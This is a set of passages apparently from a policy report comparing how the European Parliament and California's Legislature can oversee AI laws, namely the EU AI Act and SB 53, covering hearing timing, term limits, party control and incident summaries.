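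The Parliament has less power to act on what it learns. Only the Commission can formally propose a new EU law, so members who find a gap in the Act must persuade the body they supervise to propose a fix. They also have less partisan reason to keep investigating, because the Commission includes people from several parties and no opposition party takes over the investigation after an election. Many of the Act's original negotiators may leave at the 2029 European election.

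California's Legislature has been quicker than Congress to question officials. Its August hearing came 20 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, while Senator Hawley's came after 71 days. SB 53's incident summary and review of definitions also give the Legislature two occasions each year to return to the subject.

California's legislators have less experience. In 1990, voters limited them to six years in the Assembly and eight in the Senate, and cut the Legislature's budget. Bruce Cain and Thad Kousser found in *Adapting to Term Limits* (2004) that legislators did less to oversee the executive afterwards. Since 2012, new members have been allowed to spend up to 12 years in one chamber, which gives committee chairs more time to learn a subject. Even so, most of the legislators who voted for SB 53 will eventually have to leave while the law remains in force.

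Democrats also control both chambers of California's legislature and the governorship, so the majority gains little by embarrassing the officials who run the programme, and the research on Congress would predict fewer investigations. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's doubts about whether developers were complying with SB 53 show that legislators will sometimes press an administration of their own party. A new governor takes office in January, within days of the first summary's due date, and may appoint new people to the emergency office. Legislators will then have to decide whether to accept an anonymised summary or call those officials in to explain it.
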